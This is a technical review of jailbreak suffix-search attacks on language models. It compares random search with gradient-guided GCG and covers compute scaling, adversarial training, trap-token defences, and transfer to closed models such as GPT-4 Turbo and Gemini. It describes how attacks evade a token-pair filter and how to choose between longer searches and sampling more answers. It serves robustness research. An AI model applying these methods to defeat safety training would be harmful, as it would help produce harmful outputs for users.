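For two models that often gave a very similar refusal, the winning entry used a gradient instead of the embedding comparison to shorten the list to 1,024 tokens likely to make that refusal less probable. These two models account for almost all of the improvement from −30.22 to −33.41. On one of them, the search found a trigger that produced more harmful answers than the one the organisers had planted (−7.09 against −5.18) and shared no tokens with it. This suggests that a search can succeed without finding the planted trigger.

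Rando and colleagues caution that in practice a defender is unlikely to have several models with the same origin but different triggers. An attacker on an ordinary chat model cannot compare such models to narrow down the vocabulary, although GCG's gradient shortlist serves a similar purpose.

### Cost compared with GCG

Each iteration of random search takes one evaluation, compared with 512 in the standard version of GCG. Ten full searches of 10,000 iterations take 100,000 evaluations, well below GCG's 256,000. Random search also needs less memory because it can discard the intermediate results of the forward pass straight away, while GCG has to store them until the backward pass has used them to compute the gradient.

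These savings don't reduce running time proportionally. GCG can score many candidates in parallel, but random search must run its evaluations one at a time, because each result determines which suffix to change next. The hand-written prompt also makes every evaluation take longer. 4,000 iterations on Llama-3-8B took 20.9 minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor.

Boreiko and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations used by random search on Llama-2-7B, a measure that accounts for prompt length, and found a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ per request. That is enough to process about 2.4 million tokens, or to run a 500-token prompt about 4,900 times. A full GCG search with 256,000 evaluations of 100 tokens each would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly ten times as many.

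In the same study, GCG averaged 28% across the ten models, compared with 89% for random search. Random search used the hand-written prompt and GCG did not, so these figures compare two complete attacks and don't show which search method is better.

Attackers can also easily adapt random search to a defence. Boreiko and colleagues built a filter that blocks prompts containing very unusual pairs of tokens, while letting through 99.9% of ordinary text. It stopped every suffix from the standard random search. They then changed the search to draw from common token pairs and to accept a proposal only if it improved the score and passed the filter. The modified attack had an average success rate of 82%.

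### Equal numbers of evaluations

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compares random and gradient-guided search without a hand-written prompt. The basic version of its method, RAILS, makes a batch of random token swaps in each iteration, scores them all and moves to the best. This is very close to GCG without the gradient shortlist. On Llama-2-7B, with 20 tokens, 250,000 evaluations and one final attempt for each method, random swaps succeeded on 42% of requests (±4) and GCG on 45% (±5).

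The result suggests that the gradient adds little on this task, although the uncertainty is large enough that the gradient could still give a moderate advantage. It also shows that random search can work on Llama 2 without the elaborate prompt. The test covers only one model and may have used few requests, since the success rates in the main results for RAILS, which come from other tests, all correspond to whole numbers out of 41.

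The full version of RAILS reached 80%, but most of the gain came from changing how the final suffix is chosen. The method records every candidate and picks 100, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search. It tests each one on the model and uses a classifier on the responses to select up to 20 for the real attack. Even with one final attempt, this raised the rate to 78%. GCG was tested without this selection step, and Liao and Sun's results suggest that it would also have benefited.

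RAILS also changes the score so that later words in the target phrase don't count until the model would produce the earlier ones. This is meant to avoid suffixes that have a low loss but fail on the first word. Removing the change lowered the success rate only from 80% to 77%, perhaps because testing whole answers already filters out such suffixes.

The results in *Claudini* are very different. Each method had 10¹⁷ operations to find a 15-token suffix that made the model output ten random tokens. *Claudini* tested the method of Andriushchenko and colleagues without its hand-written prompt or prepared starting suffixes, and scored the whole target instead of only the first token. The table shows the average loss (lower is better).

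| Model | GCG | Random search | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 12.03 | 12.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 9.82 | 11.11 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 17.45 | 17.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 12.74 | 13.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 9.62 | 10.52 |
| Average | 4.43 | 12.33 | 13.01 |

The losses are presumably averages per token, because they are too low to be totals for ten tokens. If so, GCG brought the typical probability of a target token on Llama 2 to about 1 in 63, while random search reached only 1 in 18,000. Choosing evenly among all 32,000 tokens would give 1 in 32,000, so random search had made hardly any progress.

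The evaluation budgets were probably similar in the two studies. If the model reads only the 15 suffix tokens and the ten target tokens, 10¹⁷ operations allow about 286,000 evaluations on a 7-billion-parameter model, close to the 250,000 that Nurlanov and colleagues used. The difference in tasks more likely explains the different results. A safety-trained model already gives an agreeable opening some probability, and many different suffixes may raise it. Ten unrelated tokens are much harder to produce, so helpful swaps are probably rarer and a shortlist saves more evaluations. GCG's lead over AutoPrompt was also largest when the target was an exact string. The measures differ too. *Claudini* compares losses, and two methods with different losses can have the same success rate once both get past a refusal.

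An attacker who has the weights may still prefer random search when targeting several models at once. GCG can combine gradients only from models with the same vocabulary, whereas random search can convert a suffix to text, retokenise it for each model and add up the losses. Nurlanov and colleagues used this method to find suffixes on open models, then tried them on closed ones. Adding Llama 3, which has a different vocabulary, to the models used in the search raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%. On a test set of 41 requests, that would be an increase from five successes to nine.

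## How success grows with iterations, and where it stops

Nurlanov and colleagues compared random and gradient-guided swaps at a budget of 250,000 evaluations. Results at a single budget don't show how quickly each method succeeds, so two methods with the same final success rate may have reached it at very different speeds. A method that seems ineffective after 25 iterations may work well after 250.

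In most suffix searches, the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna output exact strings, GCG soon reached a lower loss than AutoPrompt, PEZ or GBDA, then made small improvements for the rest of the run. Progress slows because helpful swaps become rarer. Few tokens in the suffix help at the start, so replacing one does little harm, but later most swaps remove a token that was helping. This is why the last token took five times as many evaluations as the first in the simplified five-token example.

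### Why success rises later than the loss falls

If the target loss is L, the probability that an answer sampled from the model begins with the target phrase is e⁻ᴸ. The same drop in loss therefore adds much more to this probability at the end of a search, when L is small, than at the beginning.

| Target loss | Chance that a sampled answer begins with the phrase |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.09% |
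| 5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 61% |

Reducing the loss from 10 to 5 makes the phrase about 150 times more likely, but an attacker who samples one answer will still almost never see it. Reducing the loss from 3 to 1 raises the chance of seeing it by 32 percentage points. The success rate can therefore stay near zero while the loss falls fastest, then climb while the loss falls slowly.

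If the model always picks its most likely token, each request switches from failure to success in a single step. A loss below 0.69 guarantees that the model writes the target phrase, because the phrase, and therefore each of its tokens, then has a probability above one half. The switch often happens earlier, at a higher loss, since each token only has to be more likely than any alternative. In the haiku example, suffix D made the model begin with "Sure" at a loss of 3.98. The loss at which a request succeeds depends on how strongly the model favours a refusal, how long the target phrase is and whether the model carries on after agreeing. The success curve for a whole test set looks smooth because requests start to succeed at different iterations.

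The average loss can also fall without any new successes. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breadth Beats Depth* that when one suffix has to work on many requests, the loss on requests it already breaks never reaches zero, so the search continues to minimise it. Suppose one request has a loss of 1.5 and already succeeds, while another has a loss of 9 and fails. Lowering the first to 0.5 improves the average as much as lowering the second to 8, and neither change breaks another request.

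The starting suffix shifts the whole curve of success against iterations. Self-transfer, which doubled the number of successes for random search on Llama-2-7B, skips the early part of that curve. A success rate after 200 iterations therefore means little unless the researchers also report the starting suffix.

### Success against compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured these curves across model sizes in *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, later retitled *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. This work introduced the RandomToken attack. Most of their experiments used Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same data, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5 models.

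They turned each model into a two-label classifier and fine-tuned it on up to six tasks. The tasks were to recognise spam, judge whether a film review is positive, choose the more helpful of two assistant replies, choose the more harmless of two replies, check whether two passwords match and decide which of two words is longer. They also tested the Qwen2.5 models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that a chat model should refuse.

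RandomToken drew ten new tokens each time. GCG also used ten tokens, with 128 candidates per iteration. BEAST built a 25-token suffix one token at a time and kept the seven best versions at each step. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct label to a wrong one, so examples that the model got wrong without any attack can't inflate the success rate.

Howe and colleagues measured the attacker's computation as a fraction of what it took to pretrain the model. All the Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, so a given number of GCG iterations is the same fraction for every size. For each model, success rose smoothly as the attacker spent more. They described the rise with a straight line:

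log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b

Here ρ is the success rate and κ is the attacker's compute. ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so a success rate of 50% has odds of 1 and a rate of 90% has odds of 9. The constant b sets the height of the line, and a is its slope, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 10ᵃ. The table shows how the success rate of an attack that starts at 10% would change with compute under two invented slopes.

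| Compute | Success with a = 0.5 | Success with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 10% | 10% |
| 10 times as much | 26% | 53% |
| 100 times as much | 53% | 92% |
| 1,000 times as much | 78% | 99.1% |
| 10,000 times as much | 92% | 99.9% |

A curve of this kind approaches 100%, but the last failures take a lot of compute to remove. When the success rate is high, the failure rate is roughly proportional to κ⁻ᵃ. With a slope of 0.5, cutting the remaining failures to a tenth takes 100 times as much compute. An attacker would probably run out of compute while the curve was still rising.

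On most tasks, extra compute raised the attacker's success rate less against larger Pythia models. For GCG on the password and word-length tasks, model size made little difference to this gain. With BEAST on the spam task, extra compute helped the attacker more against larger models.

The overall success rates varied just as much. Ten iterations of GCG changed the smallest Pythia model's labels for nearly all film reviews, but the largest model's labels for fewer than 20%. On spam, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of iterations. Each iteration takes more computation on a larger model, so attacks on larger models always required more computation in total, even when the model was no harder to fool.

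### Blind draws on the same scale

Differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to produce a smooth curve, even if the search doesn't build on its earlier progress. Howe and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to RandomToken, which doesn't use the results of earlier draws.

Suppose the chance p that a random suffix works varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the inputs. Averaging the chance that n draws all fail over the inputs gives

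∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

The success rate is then n / (n + 1), so the odds of success are exactly n, a straight line with a slope of 1. Real random suffixes succeed much less often, but the same reasoning applies. If more of the inputs have a chance of success close to zero, the slope is lower, because most of the later draws go to inputs that almost never succeed.

Comparing search with chance therefore requires comparing their success rates at equal compute. Howe and colleagues' settings allow a partial comparison. On the spam, film-review and password tasks, GCG tested 10 × 128 = 1,280 candidates and RandomToken drew up to 1,280 suffixes. GCG also computed ten gradients, which took about as much compute as 30 evaluations, so the two attacks had nearly equal budgets.

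On the other three tasks, they cut GCG to two iterations, or 256 candidates, and left RandomToken at 1,280 draws. They had set attack strength for each task to keep success rates from bunching up at 0% or 100%. This suggests that GCG with 1,280 candidates would have succeeded almost every time on those tasks, while the same number of random draws did not. This is only indirect evidence, but it points to a clear advantage for search. The helpfulness and harmlessness tasks were also easy to attack because many of the models' correct classifications were probably close calls that a small disturbance could flip. No model reached 75% accuracy on either task.

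Models trained to resist random suffixes can remain vulnerable to optimised ones. After training against RandomToken, the small models were still wrong on up to three-quarters of the examples that GCG attacked, down from more than 95%. The larger models improved even less. An earlier version of this experiment, which tested against only ten iterations of GCG, found that larger models benefited more, so the effect of size is uncertain. Training against GCG, by contrast, also protected models of every size against BEAST.

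### How adversarial training moves the curve

Adversarial training means repeatedly attacking a model and training it on the results. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. They strengthened the GCG attack from 8 iterations to 64 over the course of training. Without this increase, the model became so resistant that the attack produced hardly anything new to train on.

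A small amount of adversarial training made attacks much less successful. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

An attack budget of one-millionth of the pretraining computation is small. Pretraining takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, so for a model pretrained on 300 billion tokens, this budget is enough to run the model over about 900,000 tokens. If the budget applies to each email, as seems likely, it allows about 14 iterations of GCG on a 500-token prompt.

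The straight-line formula gives the extra compute an attacker would need to recover. If the success rate falls from 50% to 10%, the odds of success fall from 1 to 1/9. Getting back to 50% would take nine times the compute if the slope stayed at 1, or 81 times if it stayed at 0.5. The true figure could be higher, because Howe and colleagues also found that adversarial training on spam lowered the slope.

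Making the model bigger was a much less efficient defence than adversarial training. On film reviews, where size helped most, increasing pretraining compute by 3,000% reduced GCG's success from 99% to 15%. In another experiment, adversarial training that took less than 2% of pretraining compute reduced the attack's success from 95% to 2%.

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training, and plotted attack compute against training compute on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 means that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must double its own to keep the same success rate. The slopes for individual models were below 1, which favours the attacker. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the amount the attacker needs.

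The slope doesn't show which side uses more compute in total, because a developer trains once to protect every input, while an attacker must run a new attack for each one. The lines for larger models were also more favourable to the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, attacks could eventually take more compute than defence, though this extrapolates well beyond the models they trained.

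The 2% threshold also affects the comparison, because reaching it takes only enough compute to break the most vulnerable 2% of inputs. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request may need far more compute.

Training made attack success grow more slowly with iterations, but mainly for attacks similar to those in the training data. When GCG placed its tokens 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, the larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance, and the smaller ones kept less. When it placed the tokens at the beginning, training against suffixes didn't reliably protect models of any size.

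These curves are easy to measure on classifiers, where GCG's score is the probability of the wrong label and the attack succeeds once that passes one half. On a chat model, GCG raises the probability of an agreeable opening, but the answer that follows can still be harmless, so the success curve can level off while the loss keeps falling. The first results for Qwen2.5 on harmful requests resembled those for classifiers, but Howe and colleagues say that a wider range of generative models still needs testing.

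### One long search or several short ones

An attacker with a fixed budget can run one long search or several shorter ones. Let s(T) be the chance that a search of T iterations succeeds on a given request. With a budget of mT iterations, one long search succeeds with probability s(mT), while at least one of m independent searches of T iterations each succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s(T))ᵐ.

Suppose a 500-iteration search succeeds 40% of the time. If a 100-iteration search succeeds 15% of the time, five independent ones are the better choice, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, that chance falls to 23% and the long search is better.

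On the straight-line curve, low success rates grow in proportion to Tᵃ, where a is the slope, so repeated short searches look better than one long search whenever the slope is below 1. But if the slope comes from a test set with both easy and hard requests, a low slope may only mean that the remaining requests are hard, and restarting won't help much with those. The attacker needs to know how much results vary between repeated searches on the same request.

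Xiao and colleagues tested a mix of the two approaches to find one suffix that works on many requests. They ran ten searches of 30 iterations from the same starting suffix, then chose four of the resulting suffixes and improved each for another 50 iterations. The total was 500 iterations, the same as in the single search this replaced, with 128 candidates in each iteration.

They also changed how the suffixes were chosen. Ordinary GCG ranks suffixes by average loss. Their rule first keeps the suffixes that bring the most training requests below a certain loss, then ranks them by a combination of the average loss and the loss on the hardest requests. They applied this rule when choosing which suffixes to continue, when choosing the final suffix, or both. Where they didn't apply it, they used the average loss.

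The search used 20 HarmBench requests to Llama-2-7B, and the final suffix was tested on 200. Each experiment was repeated three times. The approach was also applied to I-GCG and to GJO, a variant that drops some of GCG's constraints on the target response.

| Search method | One long search | Short searches, new rule for continuing | Short searches, new rule for final choice | Short searches, new rule for both |
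|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% |

The full method did better than one long search in every row, without extra attempts, because Xiao and colleagues chose a single suffix before testing it. Breadth doesn't account for all of the improvement. With GCG, using the new rule for the final choice as well as for continuing raised success from 55.0% to 78.7% without changing the number or length of the searches. With GJO, short searches that used the average loss to decide which suffixes to continue did no better than one long search. None of these versions combines short searches with the ordinary rule throughout, so they don't isolate the effect of breadth. In a separate test, starting several searches usually gave better average results on other models than starting one.

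The experiment shows that a successful suffix doesn't need hundreds of consecutive improvements. Under the new method, the final suffix had gone through at most 80 swaps, or an average of at most four per position. A long search may fit the suffix too closely to the 20 requests it uses, which would lower the loss on those requests without helping on the others in the test.

### More answers instead of more iterations

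The attacker can also stop searching early and sample more answers. One GCG iteration with 512 candidates of 100 tokens each runs the model over about 51,000 tokens, while writing a 200-token answer to a 100-token prompt runs it over about 300. Measured in tokens, skipping one iteration frees enough compute for about 170 answers. The time saved is enough for fewer answers, because the model writes each answer one token at a time.

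If the current suffix gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, sampling 170 answers gives an 82% chance of at least one harmful answer. That is a much larger gain than one more iteration would usually bring. If the chance is only 0.001%, sampling 170 answers raises it to 0.17%, and the attacker is better off continuing the search.

The target loss gives a rough rule for choosing between running more iterations and sampling more answers. While success is rare, doubling the number of answers nearly doubles the chance of at least one success. Lowering the loss by 0.69 doubles the chance that each answer begins with the target phrase, which has about the same effect if answers that begin this way usually comply. Early in a search, the loss may fall by that much in a few iterations. Once the same drop takes hundreds of iterations, sampling more answers takes less compute.

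Extra answers can also make an attack's suffixes look more effective than they are. As with random suffixes, a fair comparison needs the same number of answers to the request without a suffix, and a reliable judge to check all the answers.

### When the curve goes flat

A success curve that stays near zero can mean that no working suffix exists, that the search is stuck or hasn't run for long enough, or that the search's score is misleading. The curve looks the same in each case, so the attacker has to change something to find out which one applies.

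GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests to R2D2, the chat model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG's suffixes. Random search succeeded on 12% when it started from the standard prompt, but a different starting prompt removed most of R2D2's resistance. The training had therefore blocked the usual routes of these searches, but the model could still be made to comply with a different prompt.

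Developers can also try to mislead the search itself. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that fine-tunes a small set of added weights so that 100 tokens that are rare in ordinary text act as traps. *Snare* reports matching results and appears to be another version of the same work.

The training has four aims. Adding a trap token to a suffix should lower the target loss, so that the search accepts it. The gradient should rank trap tokens above all others, so that GCG puts them on its shortlist. The loss for a suffix with a trap should stay too high for the attack to succeed. Finally, the model should respond to a trap with a harmless answer without a refusal phrase, so that an attack that checks only for refusals stops too soon.

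Du and colleagues tested whether a longer search could get past the defence on Qwen-2.5-7B. The attacker in this test knew all the trap tokens.

| GCG iterations | Average loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.190 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.070 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.952 | 0% |

The loss fell by about 0.12 each time the number of iterations doubled. If that continued, reaching a loss of 0.5 would take almost four more doublings, or more than 50,000 iterations. Three points are too few to establish this trend, but they illustrate how slowly a search can progress in its later iterations.

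The search was also shorter than the number of iterations suggests. Du and colleagues normally tested 64 candidates per iteration, compared with 512 in the original GCG. If they kept that setting here, their 4,000 iterations involved 256,000 evaluations, as many as the ordinary 500-iteration search that Zou and colleagues ran. The test therefore shows that the defence resists a full GCG search, but gives little evidence about one several times as long.

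In a related experiment without the defence, GCG succeeded on only four of 25 requests (16%). If the test of longer searches used the same number of requests, the difference between four successes and none could be due to chance. The results on 100 requests to each of three models are stronger evidence. They also show how many successes are left out of the defence's success rate because Du and colleagues don't count an attack as successful if its suffix contains a trap token.

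| Attack | Successes without the defence, out of 300 | All successes with the defence | Successes without a trap token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 5 |
| GJO | 208 | 91 | 0 |
| Random search with a hand-written prompt | 256 | 15 | 5 |

The defence sharply reduced GCG's success under either definition. With GJO, 91 attacks still worked, all containing trap tokens. A developer could block these by checking prompts for the tokens, but the model itself still complied. Across all five attacks, the average success rate with the defence was about 8% counting traceable successes and about 1% excluding them. The paper's abstract gives a figure below 0.01%, apparently because it treats a rate of 0.01 as a percentage.

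Du and colleagues allowed random search only five iterations per attempt, which makes that result less informative than it looks. They also took both the training and test requests from JailbreakBench, so the defence may work less well on unfamiliar requests.

The loss is a particularly poor guide to success here. Relative to its starting value, it fell further on the defended models than on the undefended ones. A search that scores whole answers, like Geisler and colleagues', might work better, but Du and colleagues designed the traps around the target loss and didn't test such a search.

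### Newer and larger models

Most of the high success rates were measured on models released in 2023 and 2024, so one could object that optimisation beats chance only on old models with weak safety training. This objection combines the claim that suffix searches succeed less often on newer models with the claim that they do no better than random tokens there.

Some results support the first claim. GCG barely worked on Qwen3-4B in 25 iterations, and Soft-GCG did worse on the larger Gemma 3 models. Du and colleagues also tried suffixes from three open models on GPT-4.1-Mini, where the suffixes succeeded on only 3% to 11% of requests. Low rates like these can reflect a short search or a suffix built for a different model. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on a Qwen3 model for ten times as many iterations as the Qwen3-4B test, and their model judge rated the attack successful on 28% of requests.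 The two studies used different requests and judges, so iterations may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that resists the attack at iteration 25 may be on the early, flat part of its curve.

A model's age is also a poor predictor of how often suffixes found on another model will work on it. The GCG suffixes that Xiao and colleagues found on Llama 2 succeeded on 5.8% of requests to Gemma-7B, from 2024, and on 44.8% of requests to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, from 2025. In one test, random search run directly on Gemma-7B succeeded on every request, so its low figure mostly reflects a poor match with another model's suffixes, not unusual robustness.

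The second claim is harder to test, because none of the experiments on these closed models included random suffixes or plain requests for comparison. But Xiao and colleagues' results show that the choice of tokens matters on at least one newer model. Replacing one long GCG search on Llama 2 with their broader search raised success on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 44.8% to 56.7%. With GJO, success rose from 41.7% to 54.2%. If any string of odd tokens worked equally well, a better search on Llama 2 would not have raised success on Gemini.

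The objection is therefore too strong for small open models from 2024 and 2025. GCG far outperformed random suffixes on Qwen2.5-3B, and random search succeeded on every request to Llama-3-8B when the hand-written prompt alone had succeeded on none. The question is still open for the largest commercial models. Attackers usually can't compute gradients or read log-probabilities on them, so a low success rate could mean that the model is robust or only that the search had to be run on another model.

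## Why a discrete space can be searched one token at a time

GCG got Qwen2.5-3B to comply with about half of the HarmBench requests after testing some 12,800 suffixes on each, a negligible fraction of the possible ones. This was possible only because the results of each round of tests guided the choice of suffixes for the next. The five-token example of random search, reduced to ten symbols and worked out in full, shows when this approach works.

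### A code with five positions

Suppose a code has five positions, each holding one of ten symbols. Only one of the 10⁵ = 100,000 possible codes is correct. An event with probability p takes an average of 1/p tries to occur, so someone who guesses a whole new code at random each time needs 100,000 tries on average.

Now suppose that each try earns a score equal to the number of correct positions. The search starts with all five positions wrong. At each step it picks a position at random, redraws its symbol from all ten, and returns to the old code if the score has fallen. With k positions wrong, it picks one of them with probability k/5 and then draws the correct symbol with probability 1/10. The chance of an improvement is therefore k/50, and the next improvement takes 50/k steps on average. Adding up the five improvements gives

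50/5 + 50/4 + 50/3 + 50/2 + 50/1 = 10 + 12.5 + 16.7 + 25 + 50 ≈ 114

The advantage disappears if the score shows only whether the whole code is right. All the wrong codes then tie. A search that keeps only improvements never leaves its starting point, because no single change can correct five positions. A search that also accepts ties wanders at random. From a code with k wrong positions, a step corrects one with probability k/50, but it spoils a correct one with probability 9(5 − k)/50. If hₖ is the average number of steps to get from k wrong positions to k − 1, then

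hₖ = (50 + 9(5 − k)hₖ₊₁) / k

Starting from h₅ = 10, this gives 35, 227, 3,085 and finally 111,110 steps for the last position.

| Method | What the score shows | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the whole code | Whether the code is right | 100,000 |
| Change one position | Number of correct positions | 114 |
| Change one position, accepting ties | Whether the code is right | 114,467 |

If a partly correct code scores no better than an entirely wrong one, changing one position at a time works slightly worse than guessing at random, because the search keeps returning to codes it has already tried.

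With n positions and r possible symbols for each, drawing whole strings at random takes rⁿ tries on average to find the target. Starting with every position wrong, a search with partial credit takes an average of nr(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) tries. Adding a position multiplies the average for random drawing by r but increases the average for the search only a little. For 20 positions and 32,000 symbols, random drawing takes about 10⁹⁰ tries and the search takes about 2.3 million.

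Researchers in evolutionary computation, which studies search by random variation and selection, have analysed this kind of hill climbing in detail. In *The Right Mutation Strength for Multi-Valued Decision Variables*, Doerr, Doerr and Kötzing (2016) prove that the search takes exactly n(r − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) steps on average when k positions start out wrong. For the five-position code, that is 102.75 steps, which is lower than 114 because their search always replaces a symbol with a different one.

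A search can also change each of the n positions independently with probability 1/n. For long codes, this takes about 2.7 times as long as changing exactly one position per step, since only about 37% of its steps do that. The choice of new symbol matters more when the number of symbols, r, is large. If the symbols have an order and the score rises as a position gets closer to its target, a search can favour small steps but sometimes make large ones. The time then grows with powers of log r instead of with r. Tokens have no such order, but their embeddings place them in a space with distances and directions, which GCG uses to shortlist replacements.

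### Partial credit from the target loss

The target loss can improve even while a suffix is still failing, so it can register partial progress. But the success rates in the experiments above don't directly show what share of token swaps lower the loss, which could be one in a thousand or one in a million.

Attacking a model is easier than solving a code of the same size that has a single correct answer and gives perfect partial credit. The code would take 2.3 million evaluations on average, while Nurlanov and colleagues' random swaps succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-2-7B within 250,000. The comparison is rough because their method tests swaps in batches, but a ninefold gap is hard to explain unless many tokens can help at each position or many suffixes succeed.

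Partial credit can still fail to guide the search when positions depend on each other. Suppose two of the five positions in the code earn credit only when both are correct. The search then gets no reward for finding one of them and may lose it before finding the other. The table shows how long the search takes to get both right when both start wrong.

| Symbols per position | Credit for each position | Credit only for both |
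|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 steps | 300 steps |
| 1,000 | 7,500 steps | 2,505,000 steps |

With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a single pair like this would stop a search that had no way around it. Searches often succeed, so either such pairs are uncommon or the search can usually reach a different suffix that doesn't need them.

In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence on how many suffix positions matter. They gave every position an adjustable weight, penalised large weights during a GCG search, and deleted tokens whose weights fell low enough. If a deletion raised the loss, they undid it. They tested 50 requests on each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-7B.

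On average, the method removed 4.1% of a 20-token suffix (less than one token) and 7.5% of a 30-token suffix (a little over two tokens). The largest reduction was from 30 tokens to 18. The average success rate, measured by refusal phrases, stayed at 77% for the 20-token suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the 30-token ones. Punctuation and function words tended to get low weights.

Most tokens in a finished suffix therefore seem to contribute something, but the amount removed also depends on how long the pruning runs. Suffixes from the faster I-GCG shrank by only 1.5% to 2.4%, and Mu and colleagues suggest that the search finished before much pruning could happen. Deleting tokens also can't show whether they work separately or only in combination. An experimenter could test this by undoing two swaps separately and then together. If the swaps are independent, undoing both should increase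 the loss by the sum of the two separate increases.

### How many suffixes succeed

A request may have many working suffixes, whereas the code has only one solution. If only one 20-token suffix in 10⁶⁰ worked, there would still be about 10³⁰ of them, but nobody would find one by drawing at random. For a search, the number of working suffixes matters less than whether they lie close to the ones it visits. Liao and Sun found thousands of successful suffixes along a single GCG run, so working suffixes evidently do lie close by for the requests that GCG can break.

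Many suffixes work on requests not used in the search. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran GCG 1,200 times on Google's Gemma-2-2B, each time for a single request, and tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most succeeded on more than 2% of them, and the strongest succeeded on 20% to 60%. This overlap between requests helps explain why self-transfer works.

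In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) kept 1,686 suffixes from the same collection, found on small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and used them to train a generator called a variational autoencoder. One of its two networks compresses each suffix into a list of numbers, and the other reconstructs the suffix from that list. After training, the attacker feeds random numbers to the second network to produce new suffixes. The generator uses neither the request nor the target model's response.

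The generator was tested on 100 requests to Llama-2-13B. None of its training suffixes came from that model. A request counted as broken if any suffix worked. The last column shows what would happen if every suffix had an independent 5% chance of working on every request.

| Suffixes tried per request | Measured success | With a uniform 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
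| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The measured rates stay close to the uniform curve at first and then fall below it, as expected if some requests are harder than others. Rajput and Subramanyam conclude that the generator hasn't settled on a few reliable suffixes, which would have given a high success rate from the first few tries. But a generator that had memorised a varied set of training suffixes could produce the same curve.

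The 5% rate for a single suffix is also no better than the rates Ciosek and colleagues found for random suffixes on Llama-2-7B, although the requests, judge and model size differ. The main comparison in *SALSA* covers five other attacks but not random suffixes or repeated plain requests, so some of the 96% could come from making 100 attempts.

The results on GPT-4o are better evidence that the generator learned something useful. With 100 suffixes per request, it succeeded on 45% of requests. Another generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, was tested with the same number of attempts and the same judge. AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 1% when its training suffixes came only from Llama-2-13B, and on 22% when they also came from two other models. If any 100 strings of odd tokens were enough, it should have done much better than 1%.

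*SALSA* also offers a mathematical argument for learning a distribution. The average success rate of the generated suffixes can differ from that of the training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no strings. In practice this guarantees little, because if only 10% of the generator's output were exact training suffixes, the distance would be at least 0.9 and the bound would allow almost any success rate. Whether new suffixes work depends on whether the generator has captured the features that made the training suffixes work, which only tests can show.

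Evolutionary computation has a similar method, the estimation-of-distribution algorithm, which learns a probability model of good solutions by repeatedly sampling from it and updating it. *Runtime Analysis of a Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm on Generalized OneMax* (Adak and Witt, 2024) proves that one such algorithm very probably solves a code like the one above in a number of tries that grows at most as r²n log²r log³n, ignoring constant factors. Like hill climbing, it relies on partial credit to avoid the exponential rⁿ tries of blind drawing. *SALSA* learns its distribution only once, from suffixes that GCG has already found, so the little computation it needs per request doesn't include the searches that produced its training data.

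### Which outputs short prompts can reach

A search can also fail because no suffix of the allowed length produces the desired output. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this for outputs of a single token. They looked for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed in front of a short Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. They used a simple greedy method for prompts of one to three tokens and GCG for longer ones.

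| Chosen token | Reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The actual next token in the passage | More than 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | At least 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46% |

The first two rows apply to each of three models, Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, and the last row is for Falcon-7B. By adding four tokens or fewer, the search turned some tokens from the model's least likely choice into its most likely one. Among the tokens the search reached, those with a low starting rank needed about as many added tokens as those with a high one.

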